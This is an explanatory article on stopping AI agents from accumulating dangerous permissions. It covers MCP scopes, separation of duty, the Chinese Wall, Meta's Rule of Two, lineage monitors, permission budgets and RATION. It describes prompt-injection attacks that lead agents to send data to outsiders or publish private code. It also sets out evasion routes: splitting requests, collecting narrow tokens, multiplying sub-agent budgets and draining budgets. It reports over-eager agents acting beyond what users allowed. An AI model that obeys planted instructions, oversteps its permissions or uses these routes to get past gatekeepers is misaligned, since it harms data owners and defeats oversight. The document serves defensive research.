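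Suppose an agent reads a file, changes a setting and sends a message, and each step needs a different permission. If the agent has all three permissions throughout, it has two unnecessary permissions at each step, for a total of six. Three of these come from having a permission too early and three from keeping it too long. If the agent receives each permission when it first needs it and then keeps it, the total falls to three, all from keeping permissions too long. If each permission lasts for only one step, the total is zero.

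The researchers applied this measure to 12 scripted tasks of four to seven steps. The table gives averages per task.

| Policy | Held too early | Kept too long | Never needed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every permission in the system, throughout | 13 | 13 | 91.3 | 117.3 |
| Everything the task needs, throughout | 13 | 13 | 0 | 26 |
| Each permission from first use onwards | 0 | 13 | 0 | 13 |
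| Each permission for one step | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Choosing permissions carefully removes most of the excess, but permissions the agent has finished with remain until they expire or someone revokes them.

Yu and colleagues also ran one email task with Qwen2 7B, another small model. After the agent sent an approved message, it received a planted instruction to send a second one to an outsider. It tried to do so in all 12 attacked runs. It succeeded in all nine under the first three policies and in none of the three with one-step leases. The agent still completed all required steps in every run.

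The one-step leases had an unrealistic advantage because the researchers told the system exactly what each step needed. None of the 12 scripted tasks used the same permission twice, so the test doesn't show how much trouble renewals would cause. The measure is still useful because an owner can apply it to a real system's logs after a task finishes.

### Step-by-step requests in the Model Context Protocol

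The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools, calls permissions "scopes". Its November revision added support for agents to start with few scopes and request more as they need them (Model Context Protocol, 2025).

These requests accumulate. Under the draft specification of the Model Context Protocol, a server that refuses an action for lack of permission tells the agent's software which scopes the action needs. The software should then request a new token covering those scopes and all the ones it requested before. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, which hosts the protocol, the July 2026 release clarified that software should keep its earlier scopes because agents' tasks can run long and need more permissions along the way.

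The rule exists for a practical reason. In *MCP Scope Step-Up Authorization*, the software company WunderGraph explains that it found a program that didn't accumulate scopes could get stuck in an endless loop of requests. But the rule has the same effect as the third policy in the table above. The agent gets no scope too early, and nothing in the procedure removes a scope after its last use. Even if a token expires, the next one can include all the same scopes. Microsoft's *MCP02* warns that permissions tend to expand over time and rarely contract.

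The rule helps a gatekeeper because each new request lists the whole set of scopes. If the marketing agent has permission to read customer records and write to a folder, and now wants to share the folder, its request lists all three scopes. The gatekeeper can compare that set with the owner's rules without consulting its own history.

However, each token is for one server. If the customer database and the shared folder are on different servers, as they usually would be, no single request includes both, so the gatekeeper still needs its own record.

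### Many narrow tokens

Attenuation's main limit is that it restricts each token separately, but a requester's authority comes from all its tokens together. Birgisson and colleagues note that people can gain authority by gathering macaroons. The marketing agent might have one token to read customer records, another to write to the folder and a third to add the analyst. Even if each token were as narrow as possible and expired on Friday, the agent could still send the records outside on Thursday. The caveats on the first token apply only when the agent uses that token, so they don't restrict what it does with the records afterwards.

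Tokens derived from one parent can't permit any operation that the parent doesn't. This gives little protection if the parent is the gatekeeper's own token, which permits nearly everything. It helps much more if the gatekeeper first creates a single token for the whole task and derives the others from that. For the market report, this token could cover sales figures without names and write access to the drafts folder, but not the right to add outsiders. The agent and its sub-agents could then divide up those permissions as they liked without being able to add the analyst. If the task grew, the agent would have to ask the gatekeeper again, and the gatekeeper could consider the rule on combinations before widening the task's token.

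The gatekeeper's check should include expired tokens. AGENTCAP's rules stop an agent from holding two dangerous permissions at the same time. If an agent reads customer records with a 30-second token and waits a minute, it no longer has permission to read them, but it may still have the records. A gatekeeper that counted only current tokens could then let the agent send an email outside the firm.

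Sub-agents' combined permissions can also exceed their parent's limit even when each token stays within it. In AGENTCAP, a sub-agent's token can't allow more calls than its parent's. But a parent with four calls could still give four to each of three sub-agents, for a total of 12, unless the system also deducts their calls from the parent's allowance. Similarly, five valid tokens for one $450 payment each would together allow $2,250 in payments to the survey supplier, which is over the $2,000 limit, so the payment system has to keep one running total for all five.

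## How can a gatekeeper recognise a forbidden combination of permitted steps?

To refuse the combination of read access to customer records and an outside analyst's membership of a folder, the gatekeeper needs a rule that forbids it and a record of which parts have already happened. The running total that catches the fifth payment doesn't work here because these permissions aren't amounts the gatekeeper can add.

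### Separation of duty

Separation of duty is a rule of this kind. It means that no one person may carry out every step of a sensitive task, so one person might order goods and another pay for them. Simon and Zurko (1997), in *Separation of Duty in Role-Based Environments*, give the example of purchase orders. Someone who both creates and approves orders can invent one and keep the money. If the two steps require different people, they would have to conspire to commit the fraud, and a conspiracy is more likely to be discovered.

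*On Mutually-Exclusive Roles and Separation of Duty*, by Li, Tripunitara and Bizri, divides a purchase into four steps: placing the order, recording the invoice, checking that the goods arrived and authorising payment. A firm might require at least three people to carry out these steps and forbid whoever placed the order from authorising the payment.

The simplest way to enforce this is never to give one person both permissions, but that isn't enough if permissions change. Suppose Bob places an order, and the firm then takes away his permission to order and lets him authorise payments instead. He can now authorise payment for his own order, although he never had both permissions at once. Some systems stop a user from taking on two conflicting roles in the same session, but as Li and colleagues point out, Bob can get around that by ending one session and starting another.

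The system can solve the problem by keeping a history of each order and checking, before Bob authorises a payment, whether he placed that order. Simon and Zurko picture the history as a three-dimensional table that shows whether each person has performed each action on each object. This approach is more flexible than a fixed division of roles, because Bob can place some orders and pay for others.

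Checking everyone's permissions in advance can also be slow. If a task must involve at least three agents, a firm with 30 agents has to check 435 pairs to confirm that no two agents together have every permission the task needs. If the task must involve at least six, the firm has to check 142,506 groups of five. Li and colleagues proved that the general problem is coNP-complete, so nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. A gatekeeper that keeps a history only has to look up who has worked on the current order.

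Simon and Zurko recommend grouping all the accounts that belong to one user, so that the duties fall to different users. An agent and its sub-agents should also be treated as one user. Otherwise, the marketing agent could order a survey and have its own sub-agent approve the payment.

### The Chinese Wall

Some combinations are dangerous even when every step is only a read. An analyst who advises one oil company, for example, shouldn't see a rival's confidential plans. *The Chinese Wall Security Policy* (Brewer and Nash, 1989) turns the financial industry's rule about this into a mathematical model that groups files by company and competing companies into classes.

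Suppose a firm has files on Oil Company A, Oil Company B and Bank A. A new analyst may open any of them first. If she starts with Oil Company A's, she may still open Bank A's, because a bank doesn't compete with an oil company, but she may no longer open Oil Company B's. If she had started with Oil Company B's files, the system would block her from Oil Company A's.

In general, the system grants a request for file *r* only if every file *c* that the analyst has already opened satisfies

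class(*c*) ≠ class(*r*) or company(*c*) = company(*r*).

The record behind this rule covers every file that the analyst "has, or has had" access to, so revoking her access doesn't reopen the rival's files. A list of current permissions wouldn't be enough. Brewer and Nash give the example of an analyst who falls ill and whose managers want a colleague to take over a client. Whether he may do so depends on which files he has read, and his clearances don't show that.

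The rule can leave a firm short of analysts. A firm with five competing car makers as clients needs at least five analysts. If all five have also chosen to read about Oil Company A, nobody is left to work on Oil Company B. This matters less with AI agents, because the owner can start a new one that has read nothing.

Information can still move between files when reading is restricted. One analyst might copy Oil Company A's plans into Bank A's file, where a colleague who works on Oil Company B can read them. Brewer and Nash therefore added a rule about writing. An analyst may write to a company's file only if she can't read confidential information about any other company.

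Sandhu (1992), in *Lattice-Based Enforcement of Chinese Walls*, objected that this makes the system almost useless, because an analyst who has read about two companies can no longer write anything. He proposed applying the limit to each running program instead of each person. The analyst could open one session for the bank and another for the oil company, but no program could read from one and write to the other. Sandhu accepted that she could still carry information between them in her head, because a dishonest analyst could always telephone a newspaper, so a firm has to trust its analysts anyway. He was worried about programs that copy data without the analyst's knowledge.

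An AI agent is more like such a program than like the trusted analyst, because planted instructions can take it over. Separate sessions help only if the agent carries no memory between them.

### The Agents Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is a similar rule for AI agents, meant to limit the damage from prompt injection. In one session, an agent should have at most two of three properties: it can process untrusted input, it has access to private data or sensitive systems, and it can change things or communicate with the outside. If a task needs all three, a person or some other reliable check should supervise it.

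Meta's example is an agent that manages someone's email. A spam message contains instructions to collect the private contents of the inbox and forward them to the attacker. The attack works only if the agent has all three properties, so removing any one stops it. The agent could read mail only from trusted senders, or work without access to private data, or send mail only to trusted recipients unless a person has checked the draft.

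A session ends when the agent restarts with a fresh context window (the text the model is currently working from). Within a session, Meta allows some one-way changes to what an agent can do. For example, an agent may browse the web first and then lose its ability to communicate externally once it opens internal systems. Restoring that ability would be dangerous because private data from those systems would still be in its context window.

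*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) therefore makes the properties "sticky". A session keeps the properties of every permission the agent has held during it, including permissions the agent has since lost. Sub-agents inherit these properties. The agent can't clear them by asking for a new session, because a session begins only when an owner starts a task. This closes the loophole in AGENTCAP, whose rules on combinations don't cover expired tokens.

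In the market-report firm, the marketing agent has read public websites and customer records. Adding the analyst would let it communicate outside the firm, so under the Rule of Two a person would have to approve the request. But an agent that reads only trusted sources may both access customer records and communicate outside, and if it were over-eager it could still send the records to an outsider. Meta warns that the rule doesn't protect against an agent's own mistakes or excessive privileges, so the owner still needs a separate rule about customer records.

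### Following the data

The Rule of Two treats everything in a session alike. *Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies* (2026) describes a similar system that gives each session a confidentiality label, which can be raised but never lowered. If an agent looks up salaries, the system marks the whole session as confidential and blocks any later upload to an outside service, whatever the upload contains.

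This kind of labelling is safe but blocks a lot of harmless work. *AgentKernel* (2026) calls it unusable for an agent's memory, since one untrusted web excerpt affects everything the agent remembers from that session. The paper's own system labels each item separately, but an attacker who obscures where an item came from may get it a safer label than it deserves.

Lineage tracking means recording which earlier files and data each new file came from. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that does this for the Cumulative Consent Ledger, a screen that helps people decide whether to approve an agent's actions. The monitor can also block actions without human input.

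For each event, it records the operation, the actual arguments, the resources involved, the observed effects and the source of the data. It takes all this from the tools, never from the agent's description of its actions. It then builds a graph of these events with three kinds of link: one item derives from another, someone copied an item to a place, or someone gained access to an item.

If *L*(*z*) is the ancestry of a file *z* that the agent writes after reading *z*₁ to *z*ₖ, the rule that a new file inherits the history of all its sources is

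*L*(*z*) ⊇ *L*(*z*₁) ∪ … ∪ *L*(*z*ₖ).

Before a consequential action, the monitor uses the graph to work out what the action would cause, and returns "allowed", "violation" or "unknown" based on that result.

Here is how it would handle the shared folder.

| Requested action | Relevant record | Effect of the action | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read customer records | None yet | The agent can read them, inside the firm | Allowed |
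| Save a draft in the shared folder | The agent has read the records and a public survey | Colleagues can open a file derived from both | Allowed |
| Add the outside analyst | The draft derives from customer records | An outsider can open a file derived from customer records | Violation |

If the agent added the analyst first, while the folder was empty, the monitor would allow that but then stop the agent from saving the draft. This works only if the monitor checks every save, not just the original request for write access.

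If the folder also held a chart from a program that the monitor doesn't observe, the monitor couldn't determine whether the chart came from customer records. So even without the draft, it should return "unknown" for the request to add the analyst.

### How well the monitor worked

Hossain and colleagues wrote 36 pairs of tasks, each with a harmful version and a matching harmless one. The harmful version involved a cumulative violation in 24 pairs and a local violation in 12. They used 12 of the 36 pairs to develop the monitor and the other 24 to test it.

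They ran both versions of each test pair five times with each of two small, openly downloadable models, once with the monitor blocking actions and once without, for a total of 960 runs. When on, the monitor blocked any action it classified as a violation or as unknown.

| Model | Monitor | Harmful runs with a violation carried out | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Off | 52 of 120 | 104 of 120 |
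| Llama-3.1-8B | On | 6 of 120 | 100 of 120 |
| Qwen3-8B | Off | 58 of 120 | 110 of 120 |
| Qwen3-8B | On | 7 of 120 | 106 of 120 |

A separate test used 240 scripted decisions, half of them violations. The monitor flagged 95.0 per cent of the local violations and 86.2 per cent of the cumulative ones. Of the 120 harmless actions, it falsely flagged five and returned "unknown" for two more. If only one action in 1,000 were a violation, rather than half, the same false-alert rate would produce about 42 false alerts for every violation, so an owner should measure the rate on ordinary work before letting the monitor block anything.

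The researchers then removed parts of the monitor, and in other tests made its job harder.

| Version | Cumulative violations flagged | False alerts | Violations carried out (Llama) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full monitor | 86.2% | 5 of 120 | 6 of 120 |
| No lineage links | 60.0% | 6 of 120 | 18 of 120 |
| No cumulative state | 20.0% | 3 of 120 | 31 of 120 |
| No comparison with the user's instructions | 37.5% | 15 of 120 | 27 of 120 |
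| Attacks designed to evade the monitor | 75.0% | 5 of 120 | 12 of 120 |
| Part of the event record missing | 63.8% | 8 of 120 | 8 of 120 |

The monitor missed four in five cumulative violations when it had no memory of what earlier steps added up to. Removing the user's instructions made it miss more violations and raise three times as many false alerts, because a general warning about sensitive actions doesn't reflect what the user has forbidden.

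When part of the event record was missing, blocking every "unknown" kept violations low, but the share of harmless tasks completed fell to 76.7 per cent. Real firms often have gaps like this in their records. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) used recorded attacks to test rules about sequences of actions, and similarly found that the rules' value depends as much on what the record contains as on what the rules can express.

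The test attacks came from only 24 templates, which the researchers wrote themselves, so these percentages are weak evidence of how a gatekeeper would perform against attackers with more time and ingenuity. The comparison between versions is more informative because every version faced similar cases. It suggests that a team with a limited engineering budget should first make the gatekeeper keep state between steps, and then add lineage.

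### Writing the rules down

A monitor needs rules precise enough for a program to apply. *Agenra* (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) presents a language for such rules. A program compares each tool call with the rules before the tool runs. The program is written in Lean, a language that can also check mathematical proofs, and the researchers used Lean to prove that important parts of the program do what they should.

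In the main example, an agent may send Alice the public part of a private report, but only once. The text must come from a tool called Sanitize, which selects the approved fields, and the address must come from a particular directory. The agent can't send the raw report, use an address from a planted message or try again after a failed attempt. If it combines public text with the raw report, the result counts as confidential.

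The market-report firm could write a similar rule for its shared folder. Once the analyst has joined, the agent may save only the output of a tool that calculates sales totals, and not the records or anything else derived from them.

Even careful rules can have gaps. The first version of the rules for Alice's report required only that the text be public, so the agent could have sent her unrelated public text. The researchers added the rule about Sanitize, then noticed that an attacker could pass other material through the tool and have the agent send that instead. They needed another rule about what went into Sanitize.

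Widening a permission can also block a legitimate task and allow something the owner meant to forbid. Suppose an agent may delete file B once under its first permission and file A once under its second, and the system always uses the first permission that fits. The owner then widens the first permission to cover either file. If the agent now deletes A, it uses up the first permission and can no longer delete B. But it can delete A a second time if it restores the file in between.

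Agenra can check whether a change preserves the tasks that worked before. The researchers wrote 51 changes, and the checks approved all 21 that preserved those tasks and none of the 30 that didn't. But an approved change can still be unsafe. For example, letting the agent send the report twice preserves every earlier task.

In one test with a Qwen model, planted instructions led an unguarded agent to send the raw report in 15 of 20 runs. With an earlier version of the Agenra rules, it never did. A simpler guard the researchers wrote by hand for this task did equally well, so the main advantage of a rule language is probably that owners can check their rules as they change. *Tether* (2026) takes this checking further. The owner describes a bad state, and a language model tries to prove that no sequence of actions, however long, can reach it. Lean checks the proof. If the rules are faulty,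 the model looks for a sequence that does reach the bad state.

### Naming what is forbidden

All these methods require someone to say in advance what must not happen. Shivakumar and colleagues say explicitly that their monitor can't supply a rule the owner left out. Listing dangerous combinations of permissions quickly becomes impractical, because twenty permissions form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, and a new tool adds more.

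Naming the forbidden outcome takes less work. The rule "No outsider may be able to read anything derived from customer records" covers the shared folder, an email attachment and any tool the firm buys next year, provided the monitor knows what the tool does. But the rule doesn't cover outcomes nobody thought of. If the marketing agent sends one survey supplier's confidential prices to a rival, it breaks no rule about customers. A language model acting as gatekeeper might detect the problem, so the owner could use one alongside the fixed rules, with power to refuse requests the rules allow but not to approve requests they forbid.

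### Copies that leave no trace

A monitor can follow data only through the tools it observes. If an employee photographs the customer list or reads it out over the phone, the monitor has no record of it. The sticky properties in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* have the same limit, since they don't follow data that the agent passes to an unrelated person or program.

AI agents make labels harder to track because they rarely copy a file unchanged. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) points out that models paraphrase, combine and rewrite what they read, and that labels can get lost when they do. The marketing agent might read a customer's name in a record and type it into an email an hour later, with no file connecting the two.

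*Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) deals with this by marking the agent itself. Its system, Argus, runs in the operating system's kernel. An agent might read a password, pack it into an archive and upload the archive to an approved site, and each step would pass if checked separately. Argus marks any program that opens a sensitive file and any file that program then writes. The contents also reach the agent, so Argus marks the agent and every command it runs for the rest of the session, including any command that the model has typed the password into.

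### When ancestry blocks honest work

A monitor that passes on ancestry more cautiously also treats more harmless files as sensitive. Some early computer systems raised a file's classification to match the most secret document open at the time, so if someone writing a top-secret briefing looked up a spelling, the dictionary became top secret too. Likewise, once the marketing agent reads the customer records, every file it later writes has them in its ancestry, even a list of public holidays.

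Argus softens this by refusing only some of what a marked agent does. If the agent contacts an approved site, Argus no longer allows the connection automatically, but sends it to a separate reviewer program with a list of the sensitive files involved. This lets the agent keep working, though the reviewer can make mistakes.

A more predictable remedy is a tool like Sanitize, whose output the owner has agreed to release. The agent can then send sales totals to the analyst even though they come from customer records. Someone has to make sure the tool removes what it should, because lowering the label on data doesn't remove the secrets in it. Even totals can reveal what one customer spent, as with the mayor.

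## How do permission budgets work, and where do they fail?

A permission budget sets a fixed total for what the gatekeeper can grant in a period, and the gatekeeper subtracts each grant from it. Unlike a rule about combinations, a budget can limit harm that nobody named in advance. The most familiar kind is a spending limit. If the owner of the market-report firm gives the marketing agent $1,800 for surveys, the agent can make four payments of $450. A fifth payment fails because no money is left, whatever reason the agent gives.

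### Signed mandates

When an AI agent shops for someone, sellers and payment companies need a way to check its spending limit for themselves. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) does this with mandates, which are digitally signed statements of what the user authorised. According to AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, a user who will be away when the agent pays first signs an open mandate, which sets conditions such as the permitted sellers and the highest price. Once the agent finds something to buy, it signs a closed mandate for that exact purchase and amount. The seller and the payment companies then compare the two mandates using ordinary program code rather than a language model.

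AP2 calls a limit on each payment an amount range and a limit on the total a budget. The budget is for mandates the agent may use more than once. A reusable mandate for payments of up to $450, with no budget and no limit on the number of payments, would let the marketing agent pay the survey supplier $2,250 in five instalments.

An agent could also overspend by using one mandate for several purchases at once. AP2 therefore forbids an agent from presenting another open mandate until it has a receipt showing that the previous attempt failed. But this rule works only if the agent follows it, and AP2 elsewhere treats the agent as a potential attacker, so whoever releases the money should also keep a record of used mandates.

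AP2 is still developing. Google gave it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that sets authentication standards, in April 2026 (Nawrocki, 2026, *Google Donates Its Agentic Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance*). According to the FIDO Alliance, a new version published at the same time added support for payments made while the user is away. *SoK*, a survey of security for agents that handle money, found no widely adopted reference implementation of AP2 in early 2026 (Mao, Wang et al., 2026).

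In September, the head of the FIDO Alliance wrote in the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026) that the industry still had to establish open standards for agents' transactions. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) reported in October that EMVCo, which sets technical standards for payment cards, was developing a way for the companies involved in a card payment to see what the consumer had authorised an agent to do.

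### Putting a price on risk

Most of what a gatekeeper grants has no price in dollars. In December 2004 JASON, a panel of scientists that advises the US government, proposed budgeting access to secret documents by risk. The government would decide how much total risk it could accept, such as the loss of a certain number of secret documents a year. Secrecy News' *JASON PANEL CALLS FOR "RADICAL CHANGE" OF CLASSIFICATION SYSTEM* (2004) explains that this number has to be above zero, because all work involves some risk. Agencies would then share more information until they reached the acceptable level. The panel thought minimising risk was the wrong goal.

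People would spend tokens to get access. One token might represent the risk of letting an average person with Secret clearance read one document on screen for one day. A paper copy would require more tokens because the panel considered it inherently riskier than showing the document once on a secure terminal (The Washington Times, 2004).

JASON didn't explain how to calculate what a token was worth. Cheng, Rohatgi and colleagues, from IBM and the US Defense Department, tried to fill this gap in *Fuzzy Multi-Level Security* (2007). They define risk as the probability of damage multiplied by its size, and give each user a line of risk credit. Access with a risk below a "soft boundary" uses no credit, access above a "hard boundary" is forbidden, and access in between uses credit equal to the risk minus the soft boundary. If the soft boundary is 10, an access with a risk of 30 uses 20 units.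 Managers periodically compare what each user achieved with how much risk credit they used. The paper also suggests a market in which employees could sell risk units they didn't need.

Splitting a large request into small ones would work well against this pricing. Three accesses with a risk of 10 each use no credit, although together they carry as much risk as the single access that uses 20. The sum of everyone's credit can therefore limit only the risk that the system charges for, although Cheng and colleagues say that the organisation's total risk always stays below that sum.

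In *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa describe budget-aware role-based access control, developed in 2012 and 2013. Users paid for ordinary use as well, drawing on a budget each time they used a permission. The budget expired at the end of each round. Powerful roles cost more, to give users a reason to choose the weakest role that would do. Gaining extra permissions multiplied the price, and the multiplier was infinite where separation of duty forbade the combination.

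| System | What it charged for | When the budget ran out |
|---|---|---|
| JASON's tokens (2004) | Every access, by risk, form and duration | The user asked a manager for more |
| Fuzzy multi-level security (2007) | Risk above the soft boundary | The user could buy more, if there was a market |
| Budget-aware role-based access control (2012–13) | Every use of a permission, and gaining extra ones | The system flagged the user for an audit |

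None of these systems was widely adopted. *RATION* (Du, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) suggests that ordinary access control may have worked well enough while the requesters were people, who act fairly slowly and can face consequences. Budgets were also hard to use and to set. The designers of the budget-aware system worried that users would find it a burden to weigh the cost of each access, and that they might spend whatever was left before a round ended. The designers also found it hard to price every task. Secrecy News pointed out that JASON's report didn't consider how the existing system served agencies' political and bureaucratic interests, or what obstacles a new one would face.

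An AI agent can compare how much of the budget each option would use before every request without getting tired, so the burden on users matters less. But the threat of an audit doesn't deter an agent, so the gatekeeper has to enforce the budget instead of relying on the agent to be careful.

### Elastic least privilege

"Least privilege" is the principle that a program should have only the permissions its job requires. Parkinson and colleagues redesigned it for AI agents. Their version is "elastic" because an agent's authority expands during a task and then shrinks back.

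The agent always has a small set of permissions, called its baseline, which don't use up its budget. The owner also sets an envelope, which contains everything the agent may obtain without a policy change. Above these, a ceiling forbids certain operations and combinations outright. It might forbid deleting a repository, for example, or having all three properties in Meta's Rule of Two. The agent gets anything beyond its baseline as a lease, which draws on its budget for every minute the agent holds it. In the researchers' example, a lease lasts up to 60 minutes for reading and 20 for writing.

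The total charge per minute is

ρ = *s* × (*h*₁*w*₁ + *h*₂*w*₂ + … + *h*ₙ*w*ₙ),

with one *hw* term for each extra permission the agent holds.

- ***w* is the permission's power.** The researchers suggest 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering, which includes changing who may do what.
- ***s* rises as the session gets closer to a forbidden combination.** If the session already has *k* of the *m* forbidden properties, *s* is 1/(1 − *k*/*m*). With one of three properties it is 1.5, and with two it is 3. The gatekeeper refuses any request that would add the third.
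- ***h* is a surcharge for repeated requests.** It starts at 1. In the example, each earlier request adds 0.25, and that addition halves every 30 minutes. Refused requests count too.

Suppose the marketing agent's baseline lets it read public websites, which count as untrusted input, so *s* is 1.5. Write access to an internal folder then uses 4.5 units a minute. If the agent also asks to read customer records, *s* rises to 3 because the session now includes private data, and the total becomes 3 × (3 + 1) = 12 units a minute before any surcharge. Reading the records has a weight of only 1, but it adds 7.5 units a minute because it also makes the write access more dangerous. A request to add the outside analyst would complete the forbidden combination, so the gatekeeper would refuse it however much budget remained.

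The budget refills at a steady rate up to a maximum. In the example, the gatekeeper grants a request only if the current budget would cover ten minutes at the new rate. Otherwise, the request goes to the owner, who can approve extra credit for that purpose alone. When the budget reaches zero, the agent loses everything above its baseline. Sub-agents share their parent's budget, so an agent can't get more by starting copies of itself.

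The agent sees how many units each permission uses before it chooses a tool, and it can save units by returning a permission early. The researchers cite an earlier test with 544 scenarios, in which six of 11 agents chose a more powerful tool than they needed more than 30 per cent of the time. Nobody has yet tested whether showing agents the number of units would change that.

### Why splitting a request is never cheaper

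Without the surcharge, the rate depends only on which extra permissions the agent holds and which properties its session has. An agent with both read and write access therefore has the same rate whether it requested them together or separately. The surcharge can only raise the rate for separate requests.

In one of the researchers' examples, an agent has to fix a fault in a public code repository. If the agent requests read and write access at once, the two use 12 units a minute. If it requests read access first and write access six minutes later, *h* is about 1.22 for the write access and the combined rate rises to about 14 units a minute.

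The agent can still save units by holding less authority. In the example, it reads for six minutes to find the fault, holds both permissions for another six minutes, and then returns them. This uses 93 units. Taking both permissions for 20 minutes at the start would have used 240.

The budget also limits how much authority the agent can hold over time. If *e* is the total weight of its extra permissions at any moment, then over any period

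∫ *e* d*t* ≤ starting budget + (refill rate × length of period) + extra credit from the owner.

This is true because *s* and *h* are never below 1, so the agent always uses at least *e* units a minute, and the budget can't go below zero. With a starting budget of 600 and a refill of 5 units a minute, the limit for one hour is 900 units, enough to hold 15 read permissions or five write permissions for the whole hour. In practice the agent would get less, because *s* and *h* increase the number of units it uses.

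The limit applies only to authority that the gatekeeper tracks. If a tool has its own stored password that gives the agent access to another system, that access does not count toward the limit. The agent may also exceed the limit slightly if a withdrawn permission takes a few seconds to stop working.

### An agent that collects private code

Parkinson and colleagues also simulated an attack. The simulation used no real model, and they chose its settings to illustrate how the system behaves, so the results aren't evidence of how well the system would work.

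The user has access to 50 code repositories, 48 of them private. At minute 90, an agent starts summarising comments on a public repository, and one comment contains a planted instruction to collect and publish the user's private code. From minute 92, the agent requests access to one private repository each minute.

| Minute | What the agent requests or loses | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 92 | The first private repository | Granted, at 3.5 units a minute |
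| 96 | Permission to publish in the public repository | Refused because of the ceiling |
| 99 | The eighth private repository | Granted, for a total of 49.3 units a minute |
| 100 | The ninth private repository | Unaffordable, so the request goes to the owner |
| 110 | Access to all eight | Withdrawn because the budget has run out |
| 125 | Permission to publish, again | Refused because the session has already included private data |

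The ninth repository would raise the charge to about 59 units a minute. The agent needs about 590 units to cover ten minutes but has only about 450 left. It keeps asking, so the owner sees a single request for 22 private repositories from an agent that was supposed to be summarising comments, and should find it easy to refuse.

The budget limited the agent to eight repositories for 11 to 18 minutes each, but it was the ceiling that prevented publication. When the agent first tried to publish, it could already read several private repositories and had used little of its budget.

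### Limits learned from past runs

RATION, which Du and colleagues developed at the AI company Perplexity and Purdue University, counts things that a program can observe instead of assigning risk values to actions. Before a task starts, a language model reads the user's request and extracts any limits in it, such as a permitted recipient, a maximum of $200 per transfer or a maximum of three emails in total. These are hard limits, and RATION blocks any action that would break one.

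The language model also matches the task to a category of similar past tasks. Each category has a list of permitted tools, which is another hard limit. It also has three soft thresholds, for the number of tool calls, the number of calls that change data or contact someone, and the amount of text the agent's model processes. Each threshold is the 95th percentile of past harmless runs, so about one harmless run in 20 would exceed it. When an agent reaches a threshold, RATION therefore holds the action, asks the agent to reconsider, and raises the threshold by half instead of stopping the agent.

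These increases compound, so a threshold of 20 tool calls rises to 30, 45, about 68, and then 101 after the fourth intervention, roughly five times its original level. An agent that persists after every warning can do far more than agents usually do on such tasks. The hard limits stay fixed, so if a user allowed three emails, the agent cannot send a fourth.

The researchers tested RATION on four benchmarks of attacks that use planted instructions. The agent ran on GPT-5.4 for DTap, the hardest of the four, and on GPT-4.1 for the others.

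| Benchmark | Attacks that succeeded, without and with RATION | Tasks completed under attack | Tasks completed with no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| DTap | 38.7% → 16.5% | 65.7% → 69.1% | 80.7% → 80.4% |
| AgentDyn | 53.7% → 1.4% | 55.1% → 57.3% | 68.3% → 63.3% |
| AgentDojo | 62.5% → 0.0% | 58.2% → 76.9% | 86.0% → 83.6% |
| ASB | 46.8% → 0.0% | 47.5% → 59.0% | 77.8% → 80.0% |

Blocking attacks didn't require blocking much legitimate work. Another defence, which removed tools the agent seemed not to need, reduced successful attacks on DTap even further, to 11.2 per cent. But its agents completed only 27.3 per cent of their tasks under attack.

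The researchers added the controls one at a time to see which ones mattered. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded at each stage.

| Controls in use | AgentDyn | DTap, telecoms tasks only |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.7% | 42.3% |
| The user's limits on single actions | 22.4% | 17.2% |
| Also the user's limits on totals | 9.1% | 14.7% |
| Also the list of permitted tools | 5.9% | 6.4% |
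| Also the soft thresholds | 1.4% | 6.4% |

Limits on single actions stopped more than half of the otherwise successful attacks, probably because many planted instructions need only one or two forbidden actions. Running totals helped a good deal on AgentDyn and much less on the telecoms tasks, where the soft thresholds stopped no further attacks. Adding running totals also reduced the share of AgentDyn tasks completed under attack from 63.6 to 57.3 per cent. These results are good evidence for checking each action against the user's request, but weaker evidence about requesters that accumulate authority slowly.

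RATION also worked against over-eager agents. In one test with no attacker, a web page the user had asked for was missing. RATION reduced the share of runs in which agents did something unsafe, such as trying addresses the user hadn't mentioned, from 83.3 per cent without a defence to zero.

Attackers who knew how RATION worked did better. Their best method succeeded 15.7 per cent of the time on the telecoms tasks. Most of the successful attacks exploited the tool descriptions given to the agent. When the researchers restored the original descriptions before each run, the success rate fell to 1.2 per cent.

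### Requests just under the limit

A requester facing a limit on each request will try to stay just below it. *Uncertainty-Aware, Risk-Adaptive Access Control for Agentic Systems* (Fleming, Kundu and Kompella, 2025) describes a gatekeeper with such a limit. A language model gives each task a risk score, which in the paper's examples is the score of the riskiest tool the task uses. The gatekeeper sends a task to a person if its score is above 8 out of 10 or if uncertainty is high. It automatically approves a routine task that scores 7.9, and it would approve a hundred more like it because it keeps no running total.

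A budget that deducts something for every grant fixes this. The remaining weakness is that a requester may have access to several budgets. If ten agents in the market-report firm each had $1,800 for surveys, they could together pay one unverified supplier $18,000. Mao and colleagues describe a similar problem in financial markets, where many trading agents can cause a crash while each stays within its own authority. RATION's totals cover a single task, so if an agent paid $450 in each of five tasks, the total would restart from zero each time. The owner can solve this by counting payments from all agents and tasks against one budget per supplier, like the firm's $2,000 limit.

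### Draining the budget

An attacker who controls an agent can deliberately use up its budget so that none is left for legitimate work. The surcharge in elastic least privilege makes this easier because refused requests raise it too. Forty refused requests in quick succession would raise *h* from 1 to about 11. In the paper's example, write access to a public repository would then use 99 units a minute instead of the normal 9. The gatekeeper requires enough for ten minutes, which would be 990 units, but the budget never holds more than 600, so the agent couldn't get the permission even with a full budget.

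Parkinson and colleagues reply that this delays work but doesn't give the attacker any authority. An unexpectedly empty budget is also a warning sign. The owner can still approve honest requests individually, although someone has to be available to do it. Separate budgets for separate tasks would limit the disruption, but the owner would have to add them up when deciding how much total risk to accept.

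### Waiting for the refill

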